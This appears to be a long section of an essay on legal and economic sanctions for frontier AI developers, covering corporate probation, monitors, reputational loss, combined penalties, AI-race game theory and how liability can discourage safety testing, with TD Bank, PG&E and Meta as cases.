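Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, wants to penalize any company with "practical control" over an AI product involved in a crime, according to CBS News' *Florida AG proposes fines, monitorship, and state suspension for AI companies*. The penalties would include court-ordered monitoring and suspension of the company's business in the state. Suspension would be the harshest of these for both the company and the public, because it would cut off every user in the state, including those the product helps. Uthmeier's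 office is already criminally investigating the use of ChatGPT by the man accused of killing two people at Florida State University in 2025. As of September, he had not yet drafted the legislation for the new penalties, according to WLRN's *Uthmeier wants penalties for corporations with AI chatbots that contribute to crimes* (2026).

### What probation involves

A court can supervise a convicted company by putting it on probation. The US Sentencing Guidelines, which advise federal judges, recommend probation in several situations, such as when a company with at least 50 employees lacks an effective compliance programme or when supervision would make another offence less likely. Probation for a felony lasts one to five years.

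The judge can order the company to write a compliance programme and submit it for approval, report regularly on its progress, and pay to publicise its conviction. Probation officers or experts working for the court can inspect its records without warning and question its staff. If the company breaks the conditions, the judge can tighten them, extend the probation or sentence the company again. For a frontier developer, a compliance programme might cover who can switch off a model's safeguards, how test environments connect to the internet and who must respond to alerts.

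Many agreements with prosecutors also require an independent monitor, often a former prosecutor with a team of specialists. The company typically proposes candidates and pays the one the Justice Department accepts. The monitor examines the company's controls, recommends changes and later checks whether the company has made them. In 2007 the medical-device maker Zimmer expected to pay between $28 million and $52 million for 18 months of monitoring by a firm led by former attorney general John Ashcroft. In 2025 the Justice Department told its criminal prosecutors to cap monitors' hourly rates and approve their budgets.

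#### TD Bank

TD Bank's American business pleaded guilty in October 2024 to offences including conspiracy to launder money and failure to maintain an adequate anti-money-laundering programme. According to the Justice Department, the bank had left about $18.3 trillion of transactions unmonitored over roughly six years, while senior executives held down compliance spending. Three criminal networks moved more than $670 million through its accounts.

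The bank agreed to pay about $1.8 billion to the Justice Department, and regulators' penalties brought the total to roughly $3 billion. It also accepted five years of probation and three years under a monitor. TD expected to spend about $500 million in 2025 alone on repairing its controls, so the precautions were a substantial part of the cost. The bank's Canadian parent still reported a profit of C$8.8 billion for the financial year in which it pleaded guilty.

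A banking regulator also capped the assets of TD's two American banks at about $434 billion. Probation and monitoring mainly raised the bank's care level, whereas the cap limited its activity level, restricting good loans along with risky business. A similar order against a frontier developer might limit how many models it could train until its controls improved.

Slabe cites the plea as evidence that Congress is willing to make a compliance failure a crime. The comparison only partly supports him. The banking offence requires prosecutors to prove that the failure was *wilful*, and the law lists what a bank's programme must contain, but his proposed offence has neither feature.

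### Does a conviction destroy the company?

The accounting firm Arthur Andersen is the usual example of a company destroyed by a conviction. Prosecutors charged it with obstruction of justice in March 2002, after its staff shredded documents about the energy company Enron, and a jury convicted it in June. The sentence was only a $500,000 fine and five years' probation, but clients had begun leaving before the verdict, and the firm stopped auditing public companies that August. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, too late to save the firm, which had employed about 28,000 people in the United States.

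In *Arthur Andersen and the Myth of the Corporate Death Penalty* (2013), Gabriel Markoff traced what happened to publicly traded companies convicted of federal crimes between 2001 and 2010, and found none that failed because of the conviction. Many of their plea agreements also required compliance programmes.

Markoff's evidence is strong against the idea that conviction usually puts a company out of business, but it is a weaker guide to what would happen if prosecutors stopped choosing their targets carefully. After Andersen's collapse, prosecutors often offered companies deferred prosecution, which suspends the charges in return for payments and reforms. If they made that offer mainly to the most vulnerable companies, the convicted ones would have been unusually likely to survive. Markoff's study of public companies also would not have included Andersen, which was a private partnership.

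A frontier developer resembles Andersen in some respects and TD in others. It needs no licence to train models, so a conviction would not automatically close its main business. But its researchers can leave quickly, as Andersen's partners did, and its business customers can switch to a rival. The largest developers could probably survive a conviction over a contained break-in, but a smaller one that was already losing money might not.

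### Precautions chosen by a court

A fine leaves the company to decide how to avoid the next offence, while probation can require it to buy particular precautions. This can help when a company could not pay for an accident, as with the developer that had $150 million and bought no safeguards for that reason. Suppose that developer is now on probation and plans a similar release. If the monitor insists on the $7 million package, the total cost to society falls from $20 million to $13 million. Even if an overcautious monitor insists on the $12 million package, the total still falls to $16 million.

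If a solvent developer would have bought the $7 million package anyway, the same overcautious monitor leaves society $3 million worse off. The extra precautions also take engineers' time, whereas a fine moves money to the government. Probation therefore seems less likely than a very large fine to overdeter a company with poor safeguards or few assets, but more likely to burden a company that already takes reasonable care.

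The danger grows when the technology changes quickly. A developer could replace its models many times in five years, and a court order that prescribes one kind of filter or test environment might outlast the reason for it. The Guidelines reduce this risk by having the company draft its own programme. A judge could reduce it further by requiring a result, such as preventing any agent under test from reaching outside systems, and leaving the method to the engineers.

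The Californian utility PG&E shows how difficult such supervision can be. In 2017 a federal court put it on probation for five years under a monitor, after convictions arising from a gas explosion that killed eight people. In 2019 the supervising judge, William Alsup, proposed requiring the company to inspect its entire electricity grid and remove every tree that could fall on a line. PG&E replied that this could cost between $75 billion and $150 billion, and Alsup imposed less demanding conditions.

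The supervision did not make PG&E safe. While the company was on probation, its equipment started the 2018 Camp Fire, which killed 85 people. PG&E pleaded guilty to 84 counts of manslaughter in 2020. *Free Will, Responsibility, and the Corporation* reports a fine of $3.5 million, or about $42,000 per count. Another fire killed four people three months after the plea. When the probation ended in 2022, Alsup called the company "a continuing menace to California". PG&E's customers could not easily move to another utility, so a conviction threatened its revenue much less than it would a frontier developer's.

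## Reputational loss and the combined weight of sanctions

An accident can drive away a frontier developer's customers, staff and investors. This reputational loss comes on top of damages, fines, probation and exclusion, and a company deciding whether to release a model has to consider them all together.

### How economists measure reputational loss

Economists usually estimate reputational loss from share prices. They measure how much further a company's shares fall around the day bad news appears than the rest of the market would predict, and treat the difference as the total loss that investors expect. They then subtract fines and damages to get the reputational loss. If a $10 billion company's shares fall 5% further than predicted and it pays $100 million in fines and damages, the estimated reputational loss is $400 million.

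When a company has published false accounts, an estimate of its reputational loss must also subtract the fall in share price that merely corrects the earlier inflation. *The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books* (Karpoff, Lee and Martin, 2008) gives the example of a company worth $150 that trades at $165 because it exaggerated its assets. When the truth comes out, its price should fall by $15 even if nobody fines it or trusts it less.

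"The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books" covers all 585 cases of financial misrepresentation that US authorities brought between 1978 and 2002. The 384 companies with enough data lost about $153 billion in market value. Fines and class-action settlements accounted for just under 9% of that loss, and the correction of inflated prices for about a quarter. The remaining two-thirds was reputational loss, which was more than 7.5 times the legal penalties.

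Karpoff and colleagues include in that remainder not only customers' and lenders' distrust but also managers' time spent on the investigation and the cost of new controls, so anyone who adds a monitor's bill to their estimate may count some costs twice. Any mistakes in the other subtractions also end up in the remainder. But 190 of the 384 companies failed or left the stock market before their cases ended, and share prices can't capture what they lost afterwards. The researchers therefore think their estimate is too low.

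American cases also reach the public in stages, often over several years, which makes it hard to separate the effect of a case from other news. Armour, Mayer and Polo (2017), in *Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets*, avoided this problem by using British cases from 2001 to early 2011. At the time, British regulators normally announced a case only once, after setting the penalty, and investors rarely sued afterwards. The study started with 341 announcements and kept the 40 that concerned listed companies and had no leaks or other confounding news.

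The companies' shares fell by an average of 1.68% over three days. Fines came to 0.15% of market value and compensation to 0.12%, which leaves a reputational loss of 1.41%, about nine times the fines and five times the fines and compensation together. Armour and colleagues doubt that part of this loss reflected profits the companies would lose by ending the misconduct, because the loss was no larger when the misconduct had clearly raised profits.

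### Harm to customers and harm to strangers

Reputational losses in the British cases differed according to whom the company had harmed. In 26 cases it had harmed its own customers or investors, for example by selling them unsuitable mortgage products, and the reputational loss averaged 2.31%. In the other 14 it had harmed people it did not trade with, for example by failing to guard against money laundering. Those companies suffered no measurable reputational loss, even though their fines were slightly larger relative to their value.

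Pollution cases follow the same pattern. *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations* (Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly, 2005) found that polluters' losses in market value were about as large as their legal penalties. A summary by the asset manager Mirova, published under the same title, reports a sample of 478 violations between 1980 and 2000, with penalty figures for 148. Legal penalties averaged 2.26% of the violator's market value, while its shares lost only 0.62%. Without the cases that first became public at settlement, reputation seemed to explain about a fifth of the loss, but the estimate was statistically indistinguishable from zero.

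| Misconduct | Cases | People harmed | Reputational loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| False accounts, US (Karpoff and colleagues) | 384 with full data | Investors | More than 7.5 times legal penalties |
| Financial misconduct, UK (Armour and colleagues) | 26 | Customers or investors | 2.31% of market value |
| Financial misconduct, UK (Armour and colleagues) | 14 | Strangers | None measurable |
| Environmental violations, US (Karpoff and colleagues) | 478 | Mostly strangers | None measurable |

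Fourteen cases are too few to rule out a modest loss, but Brady, Evans and Wehrly (2019), in *Reputational penalties for environmental violations*, repeated the environmental analysis with newer data and again found no significant reputational penalty. They also found that legal penalties had shrunk relative to companies' market value.

The usual explanation is that customers and investors protect themselves. If a bank misleads one borrower, others have a reason to go elsewhere, but a paint factory's customers may keep buying after it pollutes a river because the paint is still good. In a column for VoxEU, Armour and his co-authors conclude that regulators should impose much larger penalties when the victims have no dealings with the firm.

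An AI chatbot that gives paying users dangerous medical advice resembles the unsuitable mortgages, and its developer would probably lose customers as well as being successfully sued. A model that helps a terrorist make a pathogen mainly harms people who have never used it. Past cases suggest that reputational loss would add little to the legal penalty for that kind of harm, which is also the most likely to exceed what the developer can pay.

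Some AI accidents fall between these two cases. OpenAI's models attacked an outside company, but a business that runs OpenAI's agents on its own network might fear the same failure there. Customers could therefore learn something about the product from the break-in, which they usually cannot do from pollution. Researchers might also leave a developer because it endangered strangers. Share prices provide little evidence so far. Anthropic, for instance, had no listed shares when the Pentagon excluded it, so its later valuation cannot show how investors reacted at the time.

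### How one finding leads to others

Companies tend to face several sanctions at once for the same conduct. The average American accounting case involved more than four regulatory announcements, and 39% of cases also involved a class action. When investors filed a class action, the company's shares fell by about another 9%.

Some of these links are legal. A conviction gives an agency grounds for debarment and lets a judge impose probation, and victims can often use it as evidence in their own suits. Other links depend on information. In a Jotwell review of an article by Sadie Blanchard, the law professor Omri Ben-Shahar explains that outsiders trust a court's finding more than a news story or an online review, because the defendant had every chance to contest it. Blanchard argues that the finding of liability does more to persuade outsiders to punish the wrongdoer than the amount of the award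 does, so even a $1 award can hurt the defendant.

A small fine can be expensive for the same reason. Suppose a developer is fined $3 million for misleading a state about its safeguards. If the finding raises the chance of an exclusion that would cost the developer $300 million from 5% to 40%, it adds an expected cost of $105 million to the fine. That gives the developer a strong reason to settle without admitting anything, as Character.AI and Google did.

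It also means that a company cannot treat the risks as independent. For example, a developer might face two possible sanctions of $300 million, each with a 30% chance. The probability of incurring both is 9% if they are independent and 30% if one always brings the other. The expected total is $180 million either way, but a $600 million bill is more than three times as likely when the sanctions are linked.

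The effect on deterrence depends on the company's finances. A developer with only $500 million cannot pay the full $600 million, so linking the sanctions lowers its expected payment from $171 million to $150 million. It also raises the chance of bankruptcy from 9% to 30%. Shareholders with stakes in many companies may care mostly about the expected payment, while a founder with most of their wealth in the company may care more about bankruptcy and decide against a release whose benefits to society would outweigh its risks.

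### A $300 million accident

In a hypothetical accident that does $300 million of harm, the developer pays $300 million in damages, $3 million in state fines and $40 million for probation and a monitor. It also loses $300 million in profit from exclusion, equal to three years' profit on federal sales of $2 billion a year at a 5% margin. Its reputational loss, not counting these other costs, is $200 million.

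The five sanctions total $843 million, or 2.8 times the harm. That would be excessive if every such accident led to all five. Under the harm-over-probability rule, it is the right amount if about 36% of such accidents do, because the developer then expects to pay about $300 million per accident. If only 20% do, the developer expects to pay about $169 million, and the sanctions are too weak.

The total also depends on whom the accident harms and who buys the developer's products.

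| Accident and developer | Total sanctions | Multiple of the harm | Share of accidents that would have to lead to sanctions for the total to be right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harms customers; developer sells to the government | $843m | 2.8 | 36% |
| Harms strangers, with no reputational loss; developer sells to the government | $643m | 2.1 | 47% |
| Harms customers; developer has no government sales | $543m | 1.8 | 55% |
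| Harms strangers, with no reputational loss; developer has no government sales | $343m | 1.1 | 87% |

The same harm can therefore cost one developer about two and a half times as much as another. The mismatch may be worse in practice, because harmed chatbot users can identify the developer more easily than the victims of an escaped agent can. The total sanction would then be highest for the accidents that are sanctioned most often and lowest for those sanctioned least often. This would overdeter one developer and underdeter the other, and changing every sanction by the same proportion would reduce one problem only by worsening the other.

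The 36% figure assumes that a developer suffers either all five sanctions or none. Suppose instead that 60% of accidents lead to damages but only 20% lead to the other four sanctions. The developer then expects to pay about $289 million per accident, close to the harm caused, even though the rare case with all five sanctions costs $843 million. Newspaper reports of such a case would mislead readers about what developers usually face.

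Legal sanctions may also be unpredictable. *Environmental Violations, Legal Penalties, and Reputation Costs* (Lott, Karpoff and Rankine, 1999), an early version of the pollution study, could explain very little of the variation in penalties between polluters. A developer that can't predict a penalty even roughly can't easily match its precautions to the danger.

Under negligence, most of the $843 million should threaten only careless companies. Careful companies are less protected from reputational loss, because customers may leave even after an accident that no reasonable precaution would have prevented.

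### Should courts subtract reputational losses from damages?

If customers have already punished a company, a court could reduce the damages it owes. The law professors Robert Cooter and Ariel Porat proposed this in *Should Courts Deduct Non-Legal Sanctions from Damages?* (2001). They observe that a non-legal sanction usually benefits somebody else. When a developer loses customers, for example, its rivals gain them.

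Suppose the $300 million accident also costs the developer $200 million in profits, all of which go to rivals. The rivals' gains offset the lost profits, so society is $300 million worse off. But the developer loses $500 million if it pays full damages. Cutting the damages to $100 million brings its loss down to $300 million.

If rivals gained only $150 million, perhaps because their products suited the customers less well, the accident would cost society $350 million. The court should then subtract the rivals' gain from damages, so that the developer bears $350 million in total. Because courts can rarely measure that gain, Cooter and Porat propose subtracting the wrongdoer's own loss instead. They accept that this would significantly reduce damages in tort and contract cases.

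The economists Polinsky and Shavell suggested in 2011 that the law might not need to impose any penalties in some markets where informal penalties are large enough.

The proposal works badly when developers often escape sanctions. If only 36% of accidents lead to sanctions, the $843 million total is already right and the court should subtract nothing. Subtracting the lost profits from both exclusion and reputation would reduce the damages to zero, so victims would receive nothing, and the developer would expect to lose about $195 million for each accident that does $300 million of harm.

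Another difficulty, which Iacobucci (2014) raises in *On the Interaction between Legal and Reputational Sanctions*, is that the reputational loss depends on the legal penalty. In his model, obeying a rule is cheap for some companies and expensive for others. Customers prefer the first kind but can tell them apart only by watching who obeys.

Suppose obeying the rule costs the first company $60 million and the second $130 million. A company will later earn $100 million if customers recognise it as the first kind, $20 million if they recognise it as the second kind, and $70 million if they cannot tell. With an expected fine of $40 million, only the first company obeys. The second breaks the rule because the expected fine and the $80 million in lost later profits total $120 million, which is less than the $130 million cost of obeying.

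If the expected fine rises to $90 million, both companies obey and customers can no longer tell them apart. A company that broke the rule would fall from $70 million to $20 million, so its reputational loss would be only $50 million. With other figures, a higher fine can increase the reputational loss. A court that subtracts an estimated reputational loss from a penalty may therefore change the loss it estimated.

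Besides deterring breaches, the law in this model can help customers identify the safer company by setting a moderate penalty that only that company finds worth avoiding. Iacobucci argues that this information can sometimes be worth more than deterring every breach. This could matter for AI because customers could learn which developers test their models thoroughly, although they would learn only about conduct they can observe.

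Baker and Choi (2018), in *Reputation and Litigation*, give a reason to keep damages high even when customers punish misconduct. In their model, a company sells to a series of customers who cannot see its effort. Raising damages leads to more lawsuits, which are costly, but it also makes the company pay more in the suits that customers would have brought anyway. Strengthening the reputational sanction has no equivalent second effect, which gives legal sanctions an advantage. A court that replaced damages with reputational loss might therefore choose the more expensive deterrent.

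For frontier developers, subtracting reputational losses would probably make the most difference in chatbot cases, where victims are customers and can identify the company. It would make little difference after an engineered pandemic, because the evidence on harm to strangers suggests that the reputational losses would be small.

### The Justice Department's policy on duplicate penalties

US prosecutors have a more limited way to avoid excessive totals. In May 2018, Deputy Attorney General Rod Rosenstein announced a policy against "piling on", an American football term for jumping on a player who is already down. Under the policy, Justice Department lawyers should coordinate their penalties with one another and consider what a company is paying to other federal, state, local and foreign authorities for the same misconduct. They must not use the threat of prosecution to extract a larger civil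 settlement.

The policy does not require a discount. Prosecutors also consider how serious the misconduct was, what penalties the law requires, whether coordination would delay the case, and how promptly the company disclosed the problem and cooperated. A developer that quickly reported an escaped model would therefore have a better argument for a lower total penalty.

The following month, the French bank Société Générale agreed to a $585 million penalty over bribes in Libya, and the Justice Department credited the bank's payment in France against half of it. Without the credit, the bank might have had to pay the full American penalty as well as a French one.

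The policy would barely reduce the company's losses from the $300 million accident. If prosecutors sought a $50 million federal fine, the total would rise to $893 million, and full credit for the state fines would lower it to $890 million. The reduction is small because the policy covers only payments to public authorities, and most of the total is damages to victims, lost government sales and lost customers. The policy also does not bind state attorneys general, and a company cannot enforce it in court.

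### Punishment in models of an AI race

The computer scientist The Anh Han and his co-authors have used game theory to study when punishing unsafe developers does more harm than good. Han, Luís Moniz Pereira, Francisco Santos and Tom Lenaerts published the basic model in 2020. In it, developers race through a series of steps towards a large prize. Careful developers take all precautions, while risk-takers skip them and move faster but may suffer a disaster that wipes out their own gains. Over time, developers tend to copy whichever strategy brings larger gains.

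Suppose risk-takers move *s* times as fast as careful developers and suffer a disaster with probability *p*. When the prize is far larger than the other costs, the results depend on these two numbers. If two careful rivals share the prize, let each one's expected gain per unit of time be 1. If two risk-takers share it, each expects *s*(1 − *p*). Care is better for the group when *s*(1 − *p*) is less than 1, or when *p* is greater than 1 − 1/*s*. If risk-takers move 1.5 times as fast, care is better once the risk of disaster exceeds 33%.

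However, care does not spread among the developers at that point. A risk-taker that meets a careful rival wins the whole prize and expects 2*s*(1 − *p*), while the careful rival gets almost nothing. Against one rival of each kind, a risk-taker expects a total of 3*s*(1 − *p*) and a careful developer expects 1. Care therefore spreads only when *p* is greater than 1 − 1/(3*s*), or 78% in the example. When *p* is between 33% and 78%, developers take risks that leave them all worse off, and sanctions could help.

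In a 2021 model by the same four researchers, developers could punish unsafe rivals by slowing them down. Strong enough punishment could make conduct safer in the middle range of risk. When the risk was low, however, it could reduce useful innovation, which the researchers call over-regulation. With a 20% risk, for example, two risk-takers each expect a gain of 1.5 × 0.8, or 1.2. A penalty that made them slower than careful developers would persuade everyone to be careful, and each developer's expected gain would fall to 1.

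Rewarding careful developers avoided this problem in several of the scenarios the group studied. In 2022 the group tested another approach, in which developers could choose to sign a binding safety pledge and were punished only if they broke it. In short races, this produced good results at every level of risk, because developers could decline to sign when the risk was low.

The finding of over-regulation depends heavily on the fact that these models include only developers' gains and losses, not harm to outsiders. If each disaster also caused outsiders a loss equal to a careful developer's expected gain from the race, the advantage of risk-taking in the 20% example would disappear. The harm to outsiders would be far larger for an AI system that could help to start a pandemic. The models are more informative about low-risk products whose failures mainly hurt the company that made them.

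The models also assume that everyone knows the risk, but regulators and developers disagree about it. A regulator that cannot tell a 20% risk from a 40% one cannot know whether punishment would help. The models still show that a penalty for every skipped precaution can be too strict even if it never falls on the wrong company.

A penalty can also backfire by falling on the wrong company. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models a developer that builds a general-purpose system and a specialist that adapts it, such as for medical use. The two companies share the revenue, and each can pay to make the product safer. A regulator can set a minimum level of safety, with strict penalties, for either company or both.

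In the simplest version of the model, suppose that both companies have the same costs, split the revenue equally and would each add half a unit of safety without any rule, giving the product one unit in total. If the regulator requires the specialist to deliver at least 0.9 units, the developer can add nothing and rely on the specialist to meet the minimum alone. The product then has 0.9 units of safety, less than it would have without the rule. The specialist still makes a small profit and stays in business.

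The rule backfires because it is weak and applies only to the specialist. Laufer and colleagues find that suitable minimums for both companies can make the product safer and more capable than it would be with no rule, and leave both companies better off. Contracts that shift liability from the developer to its business customers could have a similar effect to the weak rule.

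## How liability can discourage safety research and disclosure

A sanction can also backfire by discouraging a developer from finding out what its models do. Suppose a developer tests a chatbot before release and finds that it sometimes encourages suicidal users to harm themselves. An engineer writes a report for the launch managers, who add safeguards and release the chatbot. A year later, a user dies and the family sues. The court makes the company hand over the report, which the family can use to show that the chatbot could cause this kind of harm and that the company knew.

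Proof of knowledge matters most for punitive damages, because consciously disregarding a substantial risk can count as recklessness. If the company had skipped the test, its lawyers could say that nobody there knew of the danger. Their case would also be easier if the engineer had warned the managers by phone and written nothing down.

### Why the problem may be worse for AI

Ramakrishnan argues that companies are reluctant to test partly because of market pressure, since bad findings can embarrass a company even if nobody sues. The risk of lawsuits adds to this reluctance. A company can cite its tests to show that it took reasonable care, but the same documents can help plaintiffs prove that its product caused the harm and that it knew of the risk. The same pattern appeared in litigation over toxic chemicals, where a manufacturer could rationally decide that testing was against its interests.

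He expects the pattern to be stronger in AI because regulators push manufacturers in other industries to test. For example, US agencies can require chemical companies to test their substances, and can investigate carmakers and order recalls. Frontier AI developers face no comparable US regulator. State laws on frontier AI only partly fill the gap, since they mostly hold a developer to a safety plan it writes itself. A developer worried about lawsuits could write a plan with fewer tests.

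Outsiders also find it hard to do the missing research. A university laboratory can buy paint and test it for toxins, but it can't examine a model that OpenAI has never released. Independent evaluators depend on developers for access, so they have a reason not to upset the companies they examine. Some of the gravest dangers, such as models that escape human control or help to make biological weapons, are still poorly understood. Ramakrishnan therefore thinks gathering better evidence about them is plausibly the most urgent task in governing frontier AI.

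### Would strict liability help?

Ramakrishnan considers strict liability at most a partial solution. A developer that pays regardless of fault has less to lose from evidence that it knew of a danger, but proof of bad conduct would still expose it to punitive damages, and juries would probably still award more for pain and suffering. A legislature could abolish both kinds of damages, but he thinks that would have a serious drawback, since compensation alone can leave companies with too little reason to take care.

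He also suspects that strict liability could worsen the problem. Plaintiffs would still have to prove that the model caused their injury, so evidence of causation would become even more dangerous to the developer. If a criminal uses a model in a cyberattack, a developer that runs the model on its own servers may have a log of it, whereas victims may have nothing to trace if the developer published the weights for anyone to run. Publishing is riskier for the public but safer for the developer in court. Negligence law gives the developer some reason to hesitate, because a jury could treat the decision to publish as careless, but strict liability does not.

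This objection is strongest for harms that are difficult to trace. When victims can show without the developer's help that its model hurt them, not knowing about the model's flaws gives the developer little protection under strict liability, so the developer has good reason to find them first. A family with a full record of a chatbot conversation is closer to being able to show this than the victims of an anonymous cyberattack are.

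### A test that costs the developer more than it saves

Suppose one AI model in ten has a flaw that a $1 million test would always detect. Left unfixed, the flaw causes $40 million of harm, but a $5 million fix reduces that to $8 million. Without the test, the expected harm is $4 million. Testing costs society $1 million, plus a 10% chance of another $13 million for the fix and the remaining harm. The expected total is $2.3 million, so the developer should run the test.

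Liability can lead the developer to the opposite decision. Suppose victims of an untested flaw win damages only 30% of the time, because they struggle to prove what went wrong. If the developer has tested, its report helps them win 90% of the time, and juries double the damages because the company knew about the flaw. Skipping the test then costs the developer $1.2 million on average. Testing costs more than twice as much, $2.94 million, even though the developer fixes any flaw it finds. That total consists of $1 million for the test and a 10% chance of paying both $5 million for the fix and an expected $14.4 million in damages.

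| Who pays, and under what rule | Expected cost with the test | Expected cost without it | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Society as a whole | $2.3m | $4m | Test |
| Developer: 90% chance of double damages if it tested, 30% chance of single damages if it did not | $2.94m | $1.2m | Don't test |
| Developer: 30% chance of single damages either way, because courts cannot use the test report | $1.74m | $1.2m | Don't test |
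| Developer: 90% chance of single damages either way | $2.22m | $3.6m | Test |

If the test report is kept out of court, testing no longer adds to the developer's liability, but the developer still skips the test because it pays for only 30% of the harm it causes. The test and the fix cost $1.5 million on average and prevent $3.2 million of expected harm, but they save the developer only $960,000. With single damages and the same chance of liability whether or not it tests, the developer saves money by testing once that chance exceeds about 47%. Among the cases in the table, the developer tests only when it would reliably be held liable whether or not it had tested.

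The example also supports Ramakrishnan's doubts about strict liability. Suppose strict liability raises the chance that the developer pays for an untested flaw from 30% to 60%, because victims no longer have to prove carelessness but still have to prove causation. Skipping the test would then cost the developer $2.4 million, still less than the $2.94 million cost of running it. If the legislature also abolished punitive damages, running the test would cost only $2.22 million, and the developer would run it.

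These percentages are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones for frontier AI. The result depends mainly on how often a developer that didn't look for a danger has to pay when that danger causes harm.

### When records help the developer

Too little testing can also hurt a company in court. The Raine family alleges in its complaint that Sam Altman brought forward the launch of GPT-4o, the model their son used, to beat a Google release by a day, and squeezed months of planned safety evaluation into a week. In its answer, OpenAI said that it had tested the model thoroughly, including for users' mental health, and cited its published safety scorecard.

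Under a negligence rule, a company's lawyers can tell its managers that good testing offers some protection against a ruinous damages award. Ramakrishnan notes that they could not make this argument under strict liability, and he worries that decisions would then pass to programmers and businesspeople who may be less sensitive to the risks.

In *Catastrophic Liability* (2025), Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues argue that thorough safety records would reduce a responsible developer's costs. They cite research on nuclear power in which judges, lawyers and insurers confirmed that good records of risk management can significantly reduce an operator's liability and make insurance and finance easier to get. They add that strict documentation rules for aircraft software have not stifled innovation in aviation.

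These comparisons only partly answer Ramakrishnan. The law requires makers of aircraft software to keep detailed records, so none of them can gain an advantage in court by having no records, as a frontier developer often can. The nuclear industry also shows that keeping records doesn't ensure that companies investigate risks. Kierans and colleagues cite a study of Japan's nuclear governance before the 2011 Fukushima disaster, which found that it encouraged "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge despite formal compliance.

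#### A written warning can force a company to act

Managers find it harder to ignore a danger once someone has written it down. If the developer in the example finds the flaw but doesn't fix it, its expected damages are $72 million (a 90% chance of paying twice $40 million). Fixing the flaw lowers its total expected cost to $19.4 million, including the cost of the fix.

The threat matters more when the fix is expensive. Suppose the fix costs $10 million and would prevent $32 million of harm. If the developer's report could never be used in court, the developer would expect to pay $12 million if it did nothing and $12.4 million if it fixed the flaw, so it would do nothing. With the report in evidence and double damages likely, it would fix the flaw. The risk that a report will be used in court therefore discourages testing, but it also makes the developer more likely to fix the flaws it finds.

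#### Can courts punish ignorance?

In negligence cases, courts consider what a reasonable company would have found out, as well as what the defendant knew. A company is not excused because its rivals were equally careless. Kierans and colleagues cite a 1932 case in which operating a tugboat without a working radio receiver fell short of reasonable care, although many tugboats sailed without one. A court could likewise find a developer negligent for skipping a cheap test that no other developer ran.

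Weil points out that a victim who proves carelessness must also show that the missing test would have prevented the injury. The test would have had to reveal the flaw, and the developer would have had to respond by adding a safeguard or delaying the release. This is difficult to prove because the test never took place and nobody fully understands how the model works.

Ramakrishnan replies that courts often relax the burden of proof in such cases. In *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), Judge Guido Calabresi reasoned that if an act is careless because it makes a certain kind of accident more likely, and that kind of accident then happens, a jury may infer that the carelessness caused it. A jury could draw the same inference if a developer never tested how its chatbot responds to suicidal users and one of them died by suicide after the chatbot encouraged him.

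The reasoning works best for well-known dangers. It works less well for a danger that only a new kind of experiment would have revealed, because a court could hardly call a developer careless for failing to invent the experiment. Ramakrishnan mentions making companies pay extra damages if they fail to investigate, but doubts that any change to liability alone would be enough.

### Internal research at Meta

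Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, employed many researchers to study its users, and juries later saw the researchers' findings. One internal presentation from 2019 stated that Instagram made body-image problems worse for one in three teenage girls. Frances Haugen, a former employee, gave the presentation and other documents to the *Wall Street Journal* in 2021. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in designing their platforms and awarded $6 million, of which Meta owed 70%. The jury relied heavily on internal documents, most of them from Meta, according to Hindustan Times' *Meta, YouTube negligence*.

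The same week, a New Mexico court ordered Meta to pay a further $375 million after a jury found that it had misled users about safety, Northeastern Global News reported. Other plaintiffs can use the research too, and Prospect says the documents will now feature in every case against the company.

Meta seems to have become more guarded about research after Haugen's leak. A news report reposted by Currier describes a clampdown on its research teams. *Meta Docs Reveal Plan To Discredit Teen-Harm Critic Haidt* (Atkins, 2026) reports that documents made public in October 2026 indicate the company rebuffed internal efforts to study how social media affects teenagers' health. According to Law360's *Meta Should Keep Research Internal, Data Whiz Tells Jury*, a senior Meta data analyst told a Tennessee jury that the company shouldn't publish its user research because the leak had shown how people could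 misrepresent it.

The clearest evidence that liability played a part is a Washington, D.C., judge's finding that Meta's lawyers had advised staff to "remove", "block" or "limit" parts of internal studies on harm to teenagers to reduce the company's legal liability (Engadget, *Meta lawyers tried to block internal research showing teen harm, judge rules*). Meta objected to the decision and said that it had not deleted or destroyed any findings. At a federal trial in August 2026, states showed that Instagram's lawyers had removed data from a presentation on teenagers' safety to reduce the chief executive's "litigation exposure risk". He testified that he had not known this (Atkins, 2026, *'News To Me': Instagram CEO Unaware Its Attys Deleted Data*).

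#### Project Mercury

The best-known example of abandoned research at Meta is more ambiguous. In 2020, Meta and the survey company Nielsen studied what happens when people stop using Facebook, in a project called Project Mercury. People who stopped for a week reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness, according to internal documents quoted in Insurance Journal's *Meta Buried ‘Causal’ Evidence of Social Media Harm, Court Filings Allege* (2025). School districts suing Meta allege that it then shut the research down.

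Meta says it stopped the study because the method was flawed. According to International Business Times UK's *Meta Buried Research Linking Instagram To Teen Harm* (2026), Meta's spokesman called the work a pilot and said it showed only that people who believed Facebook was bad for them felt better without it. The criticism is reasonable because participants knew they had given up Facebook, and their expectations could have affected their answers. But one researcher wrote at the time that the study did show a causal effect on how people compared themselves with others, and another allegedly asked whether staying silent would make Meta look like a tobacco company.

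The project also came before Haugen's leak and more than five years before the verdicts, so the company cannot have stopped it in response to either. Meta could just as easily have feared bad publicity or regulation in 2020 as lawsuits. The later clampdown followed a leak and a public scandal, so it is hard to separate the effect of liability from that of reputation. The lawyers' edits are better evidence because their stated purpose was to reduce legal risk, but they show more clearly that liability changed what the company wrote down than that it stopped research.

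#### The cost of concealment

Hiding research has also been risky for Meta. The D.C. judge refused to let it use attorney–client privilege to keep the documents out of the case. In August, another group of states went to trial in Oakland, accusing the company of concealing what it knew (The Irish Times, *US states accuse Meta of hiding research on teen social media addiction*, 2026). Four of those states had sought up to $1.4 trillion in penalties, nearly Meta's entire market value.

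Brian Boland, a former Facebook executive who testified in Los Angeles and New Mexico, said the damaging findings seemed to contradict how the company portrayed itself in public. Meta could have avoided that contradiction by publishing the findings and making fewer reassuring statements. A company can also avoid it by never doing the research, which leaves no deleted slides for a court to find.

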